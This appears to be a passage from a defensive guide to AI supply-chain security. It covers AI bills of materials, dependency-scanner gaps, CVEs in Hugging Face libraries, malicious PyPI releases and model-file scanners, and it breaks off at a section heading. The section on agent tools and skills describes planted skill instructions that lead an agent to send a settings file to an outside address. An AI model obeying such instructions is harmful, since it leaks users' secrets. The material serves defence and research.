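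The guide lists each file with the commit that last changed it, so one model can have several correct commits. In the guide's record for Qwen-7B, the repository's commit begins with ef3c5c9, the configuration file's with e7a368b and the weights' with abcb6d6. A team comparing two inventories should therefore match files by hash, because different commits don't necessarily mean different weights.

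For a hosted model, the team can record only the supplier, the model name it requests and the dates it used the model.

### What goes into an AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials holds these identifiers and much more. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) says that ordinary SBOM standards did not cover what a company needs to know about models and datasets, such as where training data came from. An ordinary SBOM may not list a model at all. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) lets authors leave out files that are not code, which could reasonably include model weights.

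On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a voluntary list of minimum elements for AI systems. The cybersecurity agencies of the seven G7 countries wrote it with the European Commission and intend it to supplement the ordinary SBOM. The list has 50 elements in seven groups, called clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What it records | Who can fill it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the record, when, and with which tool | A tool can fill in nearly all of it. The signature needs the author's signing key |
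| System-level properties | 9 | The whole application: its parts, data flows and purpose | A tool can list many of the parts. The developers have to describe the rest |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, hash, design, training and licence | A tool can fill in most of it. Only the maker knows the full training history |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's identity, hash, origin, sensitivity and licence | A tool can identify and hash a copy. Only the maker knows how people collected and labelled the data |
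| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software and hardware | An ordinary SBOM tool can list the software. The hardware needs a separate list |
| Security properties | 4 | Protections, certificates, security contacts and known vulnerabilities | The maker or operator |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime | Whoever tested or runs the system |

The G7 document tells authors to write "unknown" when they cannot compute a model's hash because they have no access to its files. CISA's rules for ordinary SBOMs also distinguish between information the author does not have and information the author is withholding. If a supplier writes "withheld" beside its training data, the team at least knows that the supplier has more information.

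The G7 agencies also considered an element for how much an AI system can do without human approval. They left it out because countries may handle autonomy differently, including through safety rules. A team that runs AI agents may still want to record what each agent can do without approval, since this affects how much damage a malicious model could do.

### CycloneDX and SPDX

The two dominant formats are CycloneDX, which is developed by OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, and SPDX, which is hosted by the Linux Foundation. Both began as formats for ordinary software bills of materials (SBOMs) and later gained fields for AI.

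| | CycloneDX | SPDX 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A component of type `machine-learning-model`, with a model card inside it | An `AIPackage`, which is a software package with extra AI fields |
| Dataset | A short description inside the model card, or a separate component | A separate `DatasetPackage` |
| Link from model to dataset | A reference in the model card | A named relationship, such as `trainedOn` |
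| Parent model | Listed as an ancestor in the `pedigree` field | A named relationship, such as `descendantOf` |
| Licence | Optional | Required for every model and dataset |
| Training method | A choice from a fixed list, such as "supervised" | Free text |

A model card describes a model's purpose, training and limits. On Hugging Face, it is usually the first page visitors see, and it is written in ordinary prose. CycloneDX records the same information in separate fields.

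SPDX is stricter because its *AI* profile, the part of the standard that covers models, requires a "concluded" licence for each model. This is the licence that the record's author believes applies after looking into it, and it may differ from the one the publisher declared. Most of the other AI fields are optional, according to nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, so a record can meet the standard and still contain almost nothing about how the model was made.

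CycloneDX has supported models since version 1.5, and its files are fairly easy to read. SPDX 3 stores a network of items and relationships, which makes it easier to find, for example, which models were trained on a particular dataset. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes a first release candidate for the next version, which revises the AI and dataset profiles and adds a profile for online services that could help with hosted models.

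A small team is usually better off with the format its SCA tool already reads. If the tool reads both, CycloneDX has a practical advantage because most of the free AI tools produce it.

Checking a record against either format doesn't show whether its contents make sense. The sample record in the CycloneDX guide gives Qwen-7B a test score of 58.2, with a confidence interval of 94.28 to 95.72. The score is far outside the interval, but the record would still pass a format check.

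### Generating a record

The OWASP AIBOM Generator is a free tool for models on Hugging Face. The user enters a repository name, and the tool reads the repository's metadata, model card and configuration, produces a CycloneDX file and scores the file for completeness. The project moved to OWASP in late 2025, and OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) lists better automatic extraction among the next goals. *ALOHA* (D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier free generator that does much the same job.

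These generators describe a model from its public page after a code scanner has detected that the retailer uses it. A generator doesn't inspect the retailer's copy, so the team has to check that the commit in the record matches the one on its servers.

Neither kind of tool records what happened when the retailer fine-tuned the model. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that does this by taking data from the training system and using a language model to write an SPDX record. The tool's developers have not yet tested it on a company's real training systems. A small team can write down the same facts by hand on the day it trains the model.

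### A record for the retailer's sorting model

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the retailer has to record both the model it downloaded and the one it runs. Warnings about malicious models will usually give the hash of the download, which no longer matches anything on the production servers. The table below uses the 13 elements of the G7 models cluster, with invented names, dates, hashes and other details.

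| Element | Downloaded model | Fine-tuned model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Name | example-lab/mail-sorter | email-sorter |
| Identifier | `pkg:huggingface/example-lab/mail-sorter@4be19c7` | `retailer:model:email-sorter:7` |
| Version | Commit 4be19c7 (shortened) | 7 |
| Timestamp | 14 March 2026 | 2 June 2026 |
| Producer | Account "example-lab". **Legal identity unknown** | The retailer, from example-lab's model |
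| Description | Sorts short texts by topic and urgency. **Parent model unknown. Limitations unknown** | Sorts customer emails. Parent: example-lab/mail-sorter at commit 4be19c7. Weak on emails under five words |
| Hash value | a07d52… | 5c3e91… |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 | SHA-256 |
| Properties | Transformer, 66 million weights | Same |
| Input and output | English text in, topic and urgency out | Same |
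| Training | **Unknown** | Supervised fine-tuning on the complaints dataset |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, as declared by the publisher | Apache 2.0 terms apply to the original weights |
| External references | Model card. **No paper found** | Training script and test report |

A tool could fill in most of the first column from the repository. The unknown entries matter most for judging the risk of poisoned data, and only example-lab can fill them in. The second column has no unknown entries, but the parent model's unknowns also apply to the retailer's model. A reader who looked only at the second column would overestimate what the retailer knows.

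The complaints dataset needs its own entry. The retailer can record the dataset's name, address, licence and hash, and can calculate simple statistics such as the number of complaints on each topic. It probably can't say who labelled the complaints or how. Someone also has to read a sample to fill in the sensitivity element, because customer complaints may contain people's names and addresses. The Spanish adapter gets an entry like the downloaded model's, with the model it was built for as its parent.

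The hosted model's entry is much shorter. The retailer can list the supplier, the model name, the input and output types, and a link to the terms of service. It doesn't know the model's hash, or any of its training history beyond what the supplier publishes.

### How complete the records are

The retailer's gaps are typical. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports results from running the OWASP generator on 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The table shows the share of records that contained each kind of information. The last column covers the 1,266 models for text classification, which is the task the retailer's sorting model performs.

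| Information in the record | All models | Text classification |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 73% | 71% |
| At least one dataset | 39% | 57% |
| Technical limitations | 17% | 36% |
| Research paper | 14% | 28% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% | 13% |

Text-classification models are better documented in every respect except licences, but more than two-fifths of them list no dataset. Of all the models in the study, 19% had no licence, dataset or paper on record. A team that finds such a model has almost no information to check and may want to choose another.

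The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100, and scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7. The score is a poor guide to how much a buyer can learn from a record. Every record gets 20 points for the basic structure of the file, which the generator creates itself. Only 30 points depend on the model card, and the average record got about 6 of those.

Some of the gaps may come from the generator rather than the publishers. None of the 97,940 records contained an intended use, although many model cards on Hugging Face have a section with that title. Only 211 records (0.2%) had a description that was more than placeholder text. A team may therefore find answers in the model card that are missing from the generated record. The study also counted whether a field had content without checking whether the content was true, so some of the completed fields may be wrong.

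### How complete the inventories are

Companies appear to overestimate how complete their AI inventories are. In a survey of more than 650 senior security leaders, published in March 2026, 86% claimed to have a complete inventory. Yet 57% of that group also admitted to "shadow AI", AI tools that employees use without approval, as TechInformed reports. The Purple Book Community, a group of security leaders, ran the survey with the security vendor ArmorCode.

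These figures mean that about half of all respondents claimed a complete inventory but also reported AI that was probably not in it. Respondents who claimed a complete inventory were only slightly less likely to confirm or suspect shadow AI than those who did not. The rate across the whole survey was 59%, which implies a rate of roughly 70% among respondents who did not claim a complete inventory.

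The survey is weaker evidence about models inside a company's own software. Shadow AI includes employees pasting text into public chatbots, which an application security team's inventory would not normally cover. Some respondents may also have meant that their list of approved AI was complete. The survey's report calls its findings directional because they rest on what people believe about their organisations.

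### Whether the list is worth making

A bill of materials protects a team only if someone uses it. CISA describes an SBOM on its own as data about components. The G7 agencies write that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient by itself and recommend connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. This works less well for models, because few malicious models have a CVE that a scanner could match. Someone on the team has to search the list whenever a new warning appears, or write a script that does it.

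An unused list can do harm if it goes out of date. CISA expects a company to be able to rule out a vulnerability if the affected component is not in its SBOM, but this works only if the list is complete and current. If a developer changed the sorting model last month and nobody updated the inventory, a search for the new model will find nothing, and the team will wrongly conclude that a vulnerability in that model doesn't affect them.

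Records can still be worth keeping even if nobody reads them in an ordinary month. Hubs delete malicious repositories soon after someone reports them, and caches get cleared, so after an attack it can be hard to establish which version a server was running. A team can find out from a record saved automatically with each build, which takes almost no effort. Making the first inventory can also immediately reveal models that nobody knew about or that no longer have an owner.

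This is a reason to keep a short list current rather than make a full 50-element record once. For each component, a small team needs the repository name, the commit, the file hashes, the parent model, the licence and the applications that use it. It should also record the employee responsible, which is not among the G7 elements. The remaining elements can wait until a customer or regulator asks for them or a risk review requires them.

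To test the inventory, the team can give a colleague the name and hash of one model in production and ask them to find every application that uses it. If the colleague has to start by searching the servers, the inventory isn't ready to be used in responding to a real warning about a model.

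## What do existing dependency scanners cover, and what do they miss?

Software composition analysis (SCA) tools cover model libraries and serving frameworks about as well as they cover other software, but they have very little to match a model, adapter or dataset against.

### How SCA matches a package to a known flaw

An SCA tool needs to know a package's name, its version and the registry it came from, such as PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. It then works roughly like this:

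1. The tool reads the project's lock file, which lists the exact version of every package, or searches a container image for installed packages.
2. It looks up each name in one or more vulnerability databases.
3. It compares the installed version with the range of versions that each record lists as affected.
4. It reports any match, usually with a CVE, a severity score and the first version that fixes the flaw.

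One such record is *PYSEC-2026-2289* (2026) from OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source packages. It lists every version of the Transformers library before 5.3.0 as affected. If the retailer has version 4.57.6 installed, the tool reports a match and recommends an upgrade. This comparison doesn't account for how the retailer's application uses the library.

### Flaws in Transformers and Diffusers

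The flaw in that record, CVE-2026-4372, let a malicious model run code even with `trust_remote_code` off. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* traces it to a field in `config.json` that the Transformers developers meant only for internal use. The library copied every field from the downloaded file into its settings, including this one. If the field contained something that looked like a repository name, the library downloaded the Python package stored there and imported it, which ran the attacker's code.

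An SCA tool would report this flaw too widely. Pluto Security found that the attack worked only in versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines with an optional package called `kernels`. A team on version 4.50 would still get an alert, because OSV also lists all earlier versions as affected. While the flaw was open, users downloaded the vulnerable versions about 232 million times but `kernels` only about 1.7 million times, so most installations were probably not exploitable this way. The exploitable ones tended to be GPU servers, which are valuable targets. SCA results also list every installed package, so a team can quickly check for `kernels` before deciding how urgent the upgrade is.

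The alert would also have come late. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0, ten days after Pluto Security reported it, but the CVE appeared 81 days after the fix. Until then, the only public notice was one item in the release notes, which mentioned "a security vulnerability" without giving its severity. A team that upgraded its AI libraries every month would have had the fix weeks before a team that waited for a scanner alert.

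Hugging Face's Diffusers library, which runs models that generate images, video and audio, had similar flaws. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) explain that Diffusers checked a repository for custom code in one step and loaded the code in a later one. If a developer did not name a custom code file, the loader put Python's empty value, `None`, into the filename and looked for `None.py`. The earlier check ignored that file, so an attacker could put any code in it.

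Another flaw, CVE-2026-45804, let a publisher add custom code to a repository after the check but before the full download, a gap of about 0.3 seconds. That is too short to target a specific user, but the publisher of a popular model could keep switching between clean and malicious versions and catch some of the people downloading it. Pinning the exact commit prevents this, because the check and the download then use the same version.

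| Flaw | Fixed in | Fix released | CVE published |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 (Transformers) | 5.3.0 | 4 March 2026 | 24 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-44827 (Diffusers, `None.py`) | 0.38.0 | 30 April 2026 | 14 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-45804 (Diffusers, timing) | 0.38.0 | 30 April 2026 | 20 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-80047 (Transformers) | No fix as of 1 September 2026 | – | 1 September 2026 |

Upgrading is not always possible. CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes CVE-2026-80047, which affects Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. The library saves a custom Python file to disk before asking whether the user trusts it. The file does not run at that point, but a later load that the user trusts might use the saved copy. A team that had upgraded to 5.3.0 to fix CVE-2026-4372 would get a new alert with no fixed version to upgrade to.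 CERT Coordination Center advises users to avoid the affected function with untrusted models and to clear the library's cache of saved code periodically.

Other flaws may have no CVE for SCA to match. Zaban and Shani also found a timing flaw in Transformers that Hugging Face acknowledged, but they give no CVE for it. A vendor can also reject a report. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw that lets a malicious model run code when a user converts it. The vendor closed the case in November 2025, and a month later Zero Day Initiative published the flaw as a zero-day, meaning that no fix was available.

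SCA works best on the ordinary software around a model. LiteLLM, which passes an application's requests to hosted models from many suppliers, had a familiar kind of flaw in 2026, an SQL injection. LiteLLM lists the affected versions as 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 and the first fixed version as 1.83.7, which is enough for an SCA tool to detect the flaw. Another flaw, CVE-2026-35030, let attackers bypass the login, but only if the customer had turned on an optional setting. A version match doesn't show whether that setting is on, so someone has to check the configuration. LiteLLM now also distributes fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them, so a scanner that relies on public records will detect those flaws only later.

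### Malicious versions of genuine packages

In October 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that version 1.107.0 stayed on PyPI for about two hours and was downloaded around 49,000 times. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen cloud credentials. Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that the malware ran every time Python started. If the package was installed on the same machine as a team's application, the team therefore could not rule out theft by showing that the application never used LiteLLM.

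A signature check would not have exposed this version because, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges, the company's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" it. The company had accidentally exposed a key in May and removed the file containing it, but never cancelled the key.

The next month, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's official Agent Framework package (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). The versions appeared within 33 minutes of each other and targeted secrets from Microsoft's Azure cloud and GitHub's build system, according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*. Teams that use only hosted models face this risk too, since they usually install the supplier's client library. A malicious version of Mistral's client library, mistralai 2.4.6, appeared in May.

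SCA can match a malicious version once a database lists it. OSV's *MAL-2026-2831* (2026) lists two versions of a malicious PyPI package under an identifier that begins with MAL rather than CVE. But in a two-hour attack, the theft could easily happen before a nightly scan runs. To keep a malicious release out, the team has to control what gets installed, usually by pinning exact versions and waiting a few days before accepting new ones. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the team needs a way to let urgent ones through.

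Attackers had also published two malicious versions of LiteLLM in March, and that case supports pinning. According to LiteLLM's statement, quoted in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, users of its official container image were unaffected because the image pinned its dependencies. The October attack reached LiteLLM's container images as well, so using an image protected a team only if it also pinned the image's version. LiteLLM believed the March attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that ran in its build process. A team should therefore pin its scanners as carefully as its other packages.

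### Why the method breaks down for weights

Dependency scanners rely on version numbers that have an order. An advisory for the Transformers library can cover every version before 5.3.0, but a model on Hugging Face usually has only commit identifiers, such as 4be19c7. These don't show which commit came first, so an advisory would have to list every affected commit. Few such advisories exist, because a bad set of weights rarely gets a CVE. The nearest equivalent is Insights DB, a public database from the security company Protect AI, which gives scan results for individual versions of models on Hugging Face.

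Fine-tuning makes it even harder to match a model to a known backdoored one, because the fine-tuned version may still contain the backdoor under a new name and new hashes. An SCA tool can trace packages through their lists of dependencies, but it can trace a model's ancestry only if someone has recorded each parent model.

There may also be no patch. A library's developers can often fix a flaw by changing a few lines of code, and users then install the new version. If the problem is in what a model learned, someone may have to retrain it, and every team that uses the model has to test it again. *AI Changes the Software Supply Chain and How We Secure It*, from Sonatype, which sells SCA tools, makes the same point. A dangerous file format is easier to fix, because the publisher can release the same weights as safetensors.

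### Where flagged models end up

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied what happens after a scanner flags a model. They searched public code on GitHub for the exact names of the 16,977 models that Insights DB had flagged by January 2026. They also used Hugging Face's records to find fine-tuned copies and public web applications, which Hugging Face calls Spaces.

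| Where a flagged model appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that also publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| As the parent of a fine-tuned model | 136 (0.8%) | 419 fine-tuned models |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One model that classifies text as positive or negative appeared in all four places. It had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. Other publishers had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had switched to safetensors. Hugging Face's scanners had not checked most of the 24, so a team that looked up one of them by name would usually have found no warning. Across the whole study, scanners had flagged only 43 of the 419 fine-tuned models, but the rest were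 not necessarily safe.

Nguyen and colleagues then examined how developers used the flagged models. They took 1,156 Python files, leaving out tests, and turned each into a graph that traces the model's name through the program. A search for recurring structures produced 195 patterns, which they sorted into four groups:

- The code passes the model's name straight to a function that downloads or loads it.
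- It stores the name in a variable first.
- It passes the name through one of the program's own functions.
- It loads the model only if some condition is true.

None of the patterns included a check of the model's hash or origin. The conditions in the fourth group covered practical matters, such as whether the model was already on the machine.

The researchers also looked for code that could trigger the problem a scanner had reported. They found 553 such places, of which 533 involved unsafe loading of files such as pickles. In 272 of those, the developer had used a loading function that has no protective setting. In the other 261, the function had one, but the developer had turned it off or left it out. Separately, 48 places in code that used Transformers had `trust_remote_code` turned on.

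### How much danger the flags show

These figures do not mean that 5,040 projects run malicious models. The most frequently mentioned model is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. Another flagged model is YOLO11, which finds objects in images and was published by its original developer, Ultralytics. Protect AI's *Ultralytics / YOLO11* (2024) marks it "Unsafe", yet other publishers have fine-tuned it at least 100 times. Attackers did use Ultralytics software to install cryptocurrency miners, but they changed its Python package, which SCA covers, rather than its models.

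A scanner may flag a file because it contains a function that attackers could misuse. Bingsu explains in *Update README.md* that the scanner marks some of their image models as unsafe only because they use `getattr`, an ordinary Python function that looks up part of an object by name. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, the publisher of a flagged model from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, is also "pretty sure" the warning is wrong. Both publishers are defending their own models, and an attacker could say the same. But the pickle file format is too common for its use to be strong evidence of an attack. Davis, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used it.

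A mention on GitHub does not prove that anyone loads the model. Only 817 of the 5,040 repositories had a mention in Python code outside tests. Mentions in the rest may be in test files, documentation or programs in other languages. Some of the 261 places with a missing or disabled setting may be safe, because PyTorch 2.6 and later keep the protection on when a developer leaves the setting out. But the search missed private code and any model name that a program builds as it runs. The list of flagged models may also be incomplete. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, about three times as many as the study covered.

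The lack of hash checks is the more useful result because it holds whether or not the flagged models are malicious. It shows that these checks are uncommon, though some developers may still do them. The method looked for patterns that many projects share, so it would miss a check that one team had written in its own way, or one that runs in a build pipeline before the application's code does.

When a scanner flags a model, a small team has reason to look for a safetensors version and find out what triggered the flag, but not enough reason to declare an incident.

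### What SCA products now add for models

Vendors have responded mostly by adding new functions alongside the matching of names and versions. Their own descriptions cover these four:

| Function | What the product does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Searches code for models and AI services, and adds them to a bill of materials | Models named only in settings or a database |
| File scanning | Inspects model files for dangerous code | Harmful behaviour that the model learned in training |
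| Download control | Checks a model against company policy before a developer can download it | Models that arrive by another route, such as a copied file |
| Package blocking | Stops a known malicious package from being installed | A malicious release that nobody has reported yet |

SafeDep, which published Singh's analysis of LiteLLM, offers a discovery tool that builds its list from evidence in the code as well as from package files. It also sells package blocking. Protect AI's Guardian combines file scanning with download control. JFrog, which sells its own scanner, scans models on Hugging Face and argues that the scanners already there produce too many false positives.

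These functions leave much of the matching problem unsolved. Before paying for a scanner, the retailer could run a short trial with its own sorting model. The trial should test whether the scanner identifies the fine-tuned version as a descendant of example-lab's model, whether a warning about the original triggers an alert for the version in production, and whether an alert gives the exact commit and explains what the scanner found. Without that explanation, someone on the team has to investigate every flag from the beginning.

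### Agent tools and skills

Developers also install tools and skills for AI agents, much as they install packages. A tool is code that an agent can call, while a skill is usually a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. SCA can check the code for known flaws such as CVE-2026-30623, which caused Anthropic's software for connecting agents to tools to run whatever command it received. But SCA cannot assess instructions in plain language. If a skill told an agent to send a settings file to an outside address "for troubleshooting", SCA would have no record to match this against and could not determine whether the request was legitimate. Opening a repository with an agent can be dangerous even if it comes from a well-known company. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its own GitHub repositories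 after attackers planted malware that stole credentials when developers opened the code in tools such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. A team can pin each skill to an exact version, read its instructions before installing it and after every update, and give the agent access only to the files and commands it needs.

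## How well do model scanners work?

Dependency scanners match names and versions, so a team also needs a model scanner to check model files for malicious code. The best free scanners catch more than nine in ten malicious files in tests, but almost all of their alerts in ordinary use are false because malicious models are very rare. A "safe" label can also mean that no scanner could read the file.

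These scanners look for code that attacks the computer that loads a model. They mostly do not look for backdoors in the weights, and none of the tests described here measured whether they can find one.

### Four ways to scan a model

Most scanners use a denylist, which is a list of forbidden functions. The scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and raises an alert if they name any Python function on the list. This is quick, but nobody can list every function in every Python library that could run a command. The method also doesn't check what the file does with a function. For example, a scanner with `getattr` on its denylist flags many harmless models, because some libraries use that function to rebuild a model.

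A scanner with an allowlist flags any function that is not on a list of permitted functions. It can therefore catch attacks nobody has seen before, but it also flags harmless models that use an unusual library. The security company Trail of Bits added an allowlist to its scanner, Fickling, after studying 3,000 pickle files from the top Hugging Face repositories. According to the company's *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), most popular models use the same few functions, so a short list covers them.

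Simulated loading also takes account of how a file uses each function. *DITTO* describes a scanner of the same name that works in four steps:

1. DITTO starts the library's normal loading function, so it finds the pickle instructions wherever the library would find them.
2. Before Python can run the instructions, DITTO takes over and follows them itself. It builds simple values as usual but puts a placeholder wherever the file would import, call or change something risky.
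3. It keeps the risky steps and whatever led up to them, and discards the rest. This cuts the average record from about 255,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) to about 28,000.
4. A language model reads the shortened record and judges whether the file is only rebuilding a model.

The object detector YOLO11 uses `getattr` to fetch the method that runs one part of its network. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling all flagged it. DITTO correctly classed it as harmless, because fetching that method is a normal part of rebuilding the model.

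The remaining design loads the model for real in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a tool can watch what a program does. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, introduce ModelShield, which works like this:

1. ModelShield identifies the file's format and makes up a suitable input, such as a random image or a short text.
2. It loads the model in a separate process and runs it on that input.
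3. It records the model's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file, connecting to another computer or starting a program.
4. It compares the sequence of requests with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. Reading a sensitive file usually counts only if the program then does something harmful, such as sending the contents to another computer.

Loading a harmless model can also produce thousands of requests, many of them from the library rather than the model. ModelShield therefore links each request to the loading or running step that caused it, even when the model starts other programs. An earlier sandbox study that Ali and Case cite did not do this, and 84% of the models it flagged were false positives.

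| Scanner | Design | Formats | Cost | Median scan time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Mainly forbidden functions | Pickle, including PyTorch and NumPy files | Free | 0.07 seconds |
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | Pickle, Keras .h5 and TensorFlow SavedModel | Free | 2.33 seconds |
| Fickling | Permitted functions, checked without running the file | Pickle, including PyTorch files | Free | 0.06 seconds |
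| ModelAudit | Forbidden functions and other warning signs | Pickle, Keras, ONNX, GGUF, safetensors, Skops and many others | Free | 2.45 seconds |
| DITTO | Simulated loading | Pickle | Free code, plus the cost of a language model | No median published. The mean is 4.2 seconds |
| ModelShield | Sandbox | 36 formats, including pickle, Keras and ONNX | Free code, plus an isolated Linux machine | 12.34 seconds |

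The first four tools are open source. PyPI lists ModelAudit under the MIT licence, ModelScan under Apache 2.0 and Fickling under version 3 of the GNU Lesser General Public License. Snyk lists PickleScan under the MIT licence. Protect AI also describes ModelScan as free to use.

ModelAudit is the only one of the six that lists both GGUF files and chat templates among its targets, though the studies below did not test this. It can also produce a CycloneDX bill of materials. By default it sends usage data, including simplified model names, to its developer, except when it detects that it is running in an automated build.

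Ali and Case measured all the medians in the table, excluding download time. DITTO's mean comes from a different computer and different files, so it is not directly comparable. These times are not a good basis for a small team to choose a scanner. At ModelShield's median speed, scanning 100 models would take about 20 minutes.

### ModelShield's results

Ali and Case compared ModelShield with other scanners on 252 harmless and 84 malicious files collected for the *PickleBall* study.

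| Scanner | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) |
| PickleScan | 79 (94%) | 16 (6%) |
| Fickling | 2 (2%) | 252 (100%) |
| ModelAudit | 82 (98%) | 91 (36%) |
| DynaHug | 84 (100%) | 252 (100%) |
| ModelShield | 47 (56%) | 0 |

DynaHug, another sandbox tool, was trained to recognize normal loading using only text-generation models, and it flagged every file in the test. Fickling's result is weak evidence about allowlists in general, because the tool could not open PyTorch's archives and crashed on some pickle instructions.

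ModelShield raised no false alarms, but its recall, the share of malicious files that it caught, was only 56%. Ali and Case examined all 37 files it missed:

- 23 ran without doing anything that ModelShield counts as harmful. Sixteen of these only printed text.
- Five needed Python packages that the test machine lacked. ModelShield caught all five once the researchers had installed the packages.
- Four attacked only Windows, while ModelShield runs on Linux.
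- Four failed before they could do anything.
- One contained no malicious code and had the wrong label.

Excluding the mislabelled file and the 27 that did no harm, ModelShield caught 47 of 56 files, or 84%. With the extra packages, it caught 52, or 93%. A team would probably want to know about those 27 too, because if a file prints a message as it loads, someone has added code to the model. Ali and Case acknowledge that malicious code may run only on a particular input or at a particular time, so a test run in which nothing happens does not prove that a model is harmless. They recommend using a sandbox alongside a scanner that reads the file.

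ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files, which is encouraging, but the test is too small to show that its false-alarm rate is zero. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless files would still raise no false alarms in a test of this size about one time in 20.

ModelAudit caught the most malicious files of any static scanner (one that reads a file without running it), but it also flagged more than a third of the harmless ones. It sometimes mistook the names of ordinary weights for dangerous functions. Promptfoo, which develops ModelAudit, reports in *open sourcing modelaudit* that the tool caught malicious models that every other scanner on Hugging Face had missed. That fits its high detection rate here, but a team that chooses it should expect more false alarms to review.

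### The 41 malicious models on Hugging Face

Ali and Case then ran ModelShield on models that users had uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models among 105,000 on Hugging Face, and none among 30,000 on ModelScope or 10,000 on Kaggle. The static scanners caught these shares of the 41:

| Scanner | Caught (of 41) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 29% |
| PickleScan | 23 | 56% |
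| Fickling | 33 | 80% |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 93% |

When ModelShield found these models, Hugging Face's own scanners had fully flagged six of them and partly flagged one more.

ModelShield selected the 41 models, so these shares are not general detection rates. Its score of 100% was guaranteed, because the list leaves out any malicious model it missed. The other scanners' shares don't count models that they would have detected but ModelShield missed.

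Most of the 41 also seem to be demonstrations rather than attacks, made by people testing scanners. Of these 41, 24 have "bypass" in their names, and several names mention ModelScan or PickleScan. A low score for ModelScan is unsurprising on files built to get past it.

Ali and Case classed only two of the 41 as real malware. One was the fake Qwen2 model from March that opened a reverse shell. The other posed as an adapter, like the one the retailer uses for Spanish emails, but it gathered information about the computer and sent it to outside servers. Nobody had downloaded it, and Hugging Face had already flagged it.

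By 19 August, ModelShield had scanned another 224,164 models on Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones, including two pieces of real malware. One posed as a version of MiniLM, a small language model. ModelShield detected it within an hour of its upload, but it already had 126 downloads by then. A team that downloads a new model immediately may therefore get it before any scanner has flagged it.

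In studies published in 2025 and 2026, researchers evaded every leading static scanner. Ali and Case tested scanners on 29 published variants, and only ModelShield caught them all.

### Why studies disagree about the same scanner

PickleScan did much worse in *DITTO*, which examined 706 harmless pickle files from popular Hugging Face repositories. PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of them, or 25%, compared with 6% in Ali and Case's study. *DITTO* then combined these files with others to make a larger test of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The table compares the error rates from both studies with the one that Trail of Bits published for its own tool.

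| Scanner | Who tested it | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Ali and Case | 6% | 6% |
| PickleScan | *DITTO* | 29% | 0% |
| ModelScan | Ali and Case | 6% | 11% |
| ModelScan | *DITTO* | 5% | 8% |
| Fickling | Ali and Case | 100% | 98% |
| Fickling | *DITTO* | 99.5% | 1% |
| Fickling | Trail of Bits | 1% | 0% |
| DITTO | *DITTO* | 0.7% | 0% |

#### Different files

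The 706 files were not a random sample. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of them and had labelled the other 21 "unsafe". Hugging Face uses PickleScan, so those 21 were very likely to count against PickleScan. The 685 may also have been harder to scan than ordinary files.

Trail of Bits' test was easier for its own tool. The harmless files came from the same hub as the files the company had used to build the list, and it made the malicious ones by adding attack code to harmless files.

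#### Different settings

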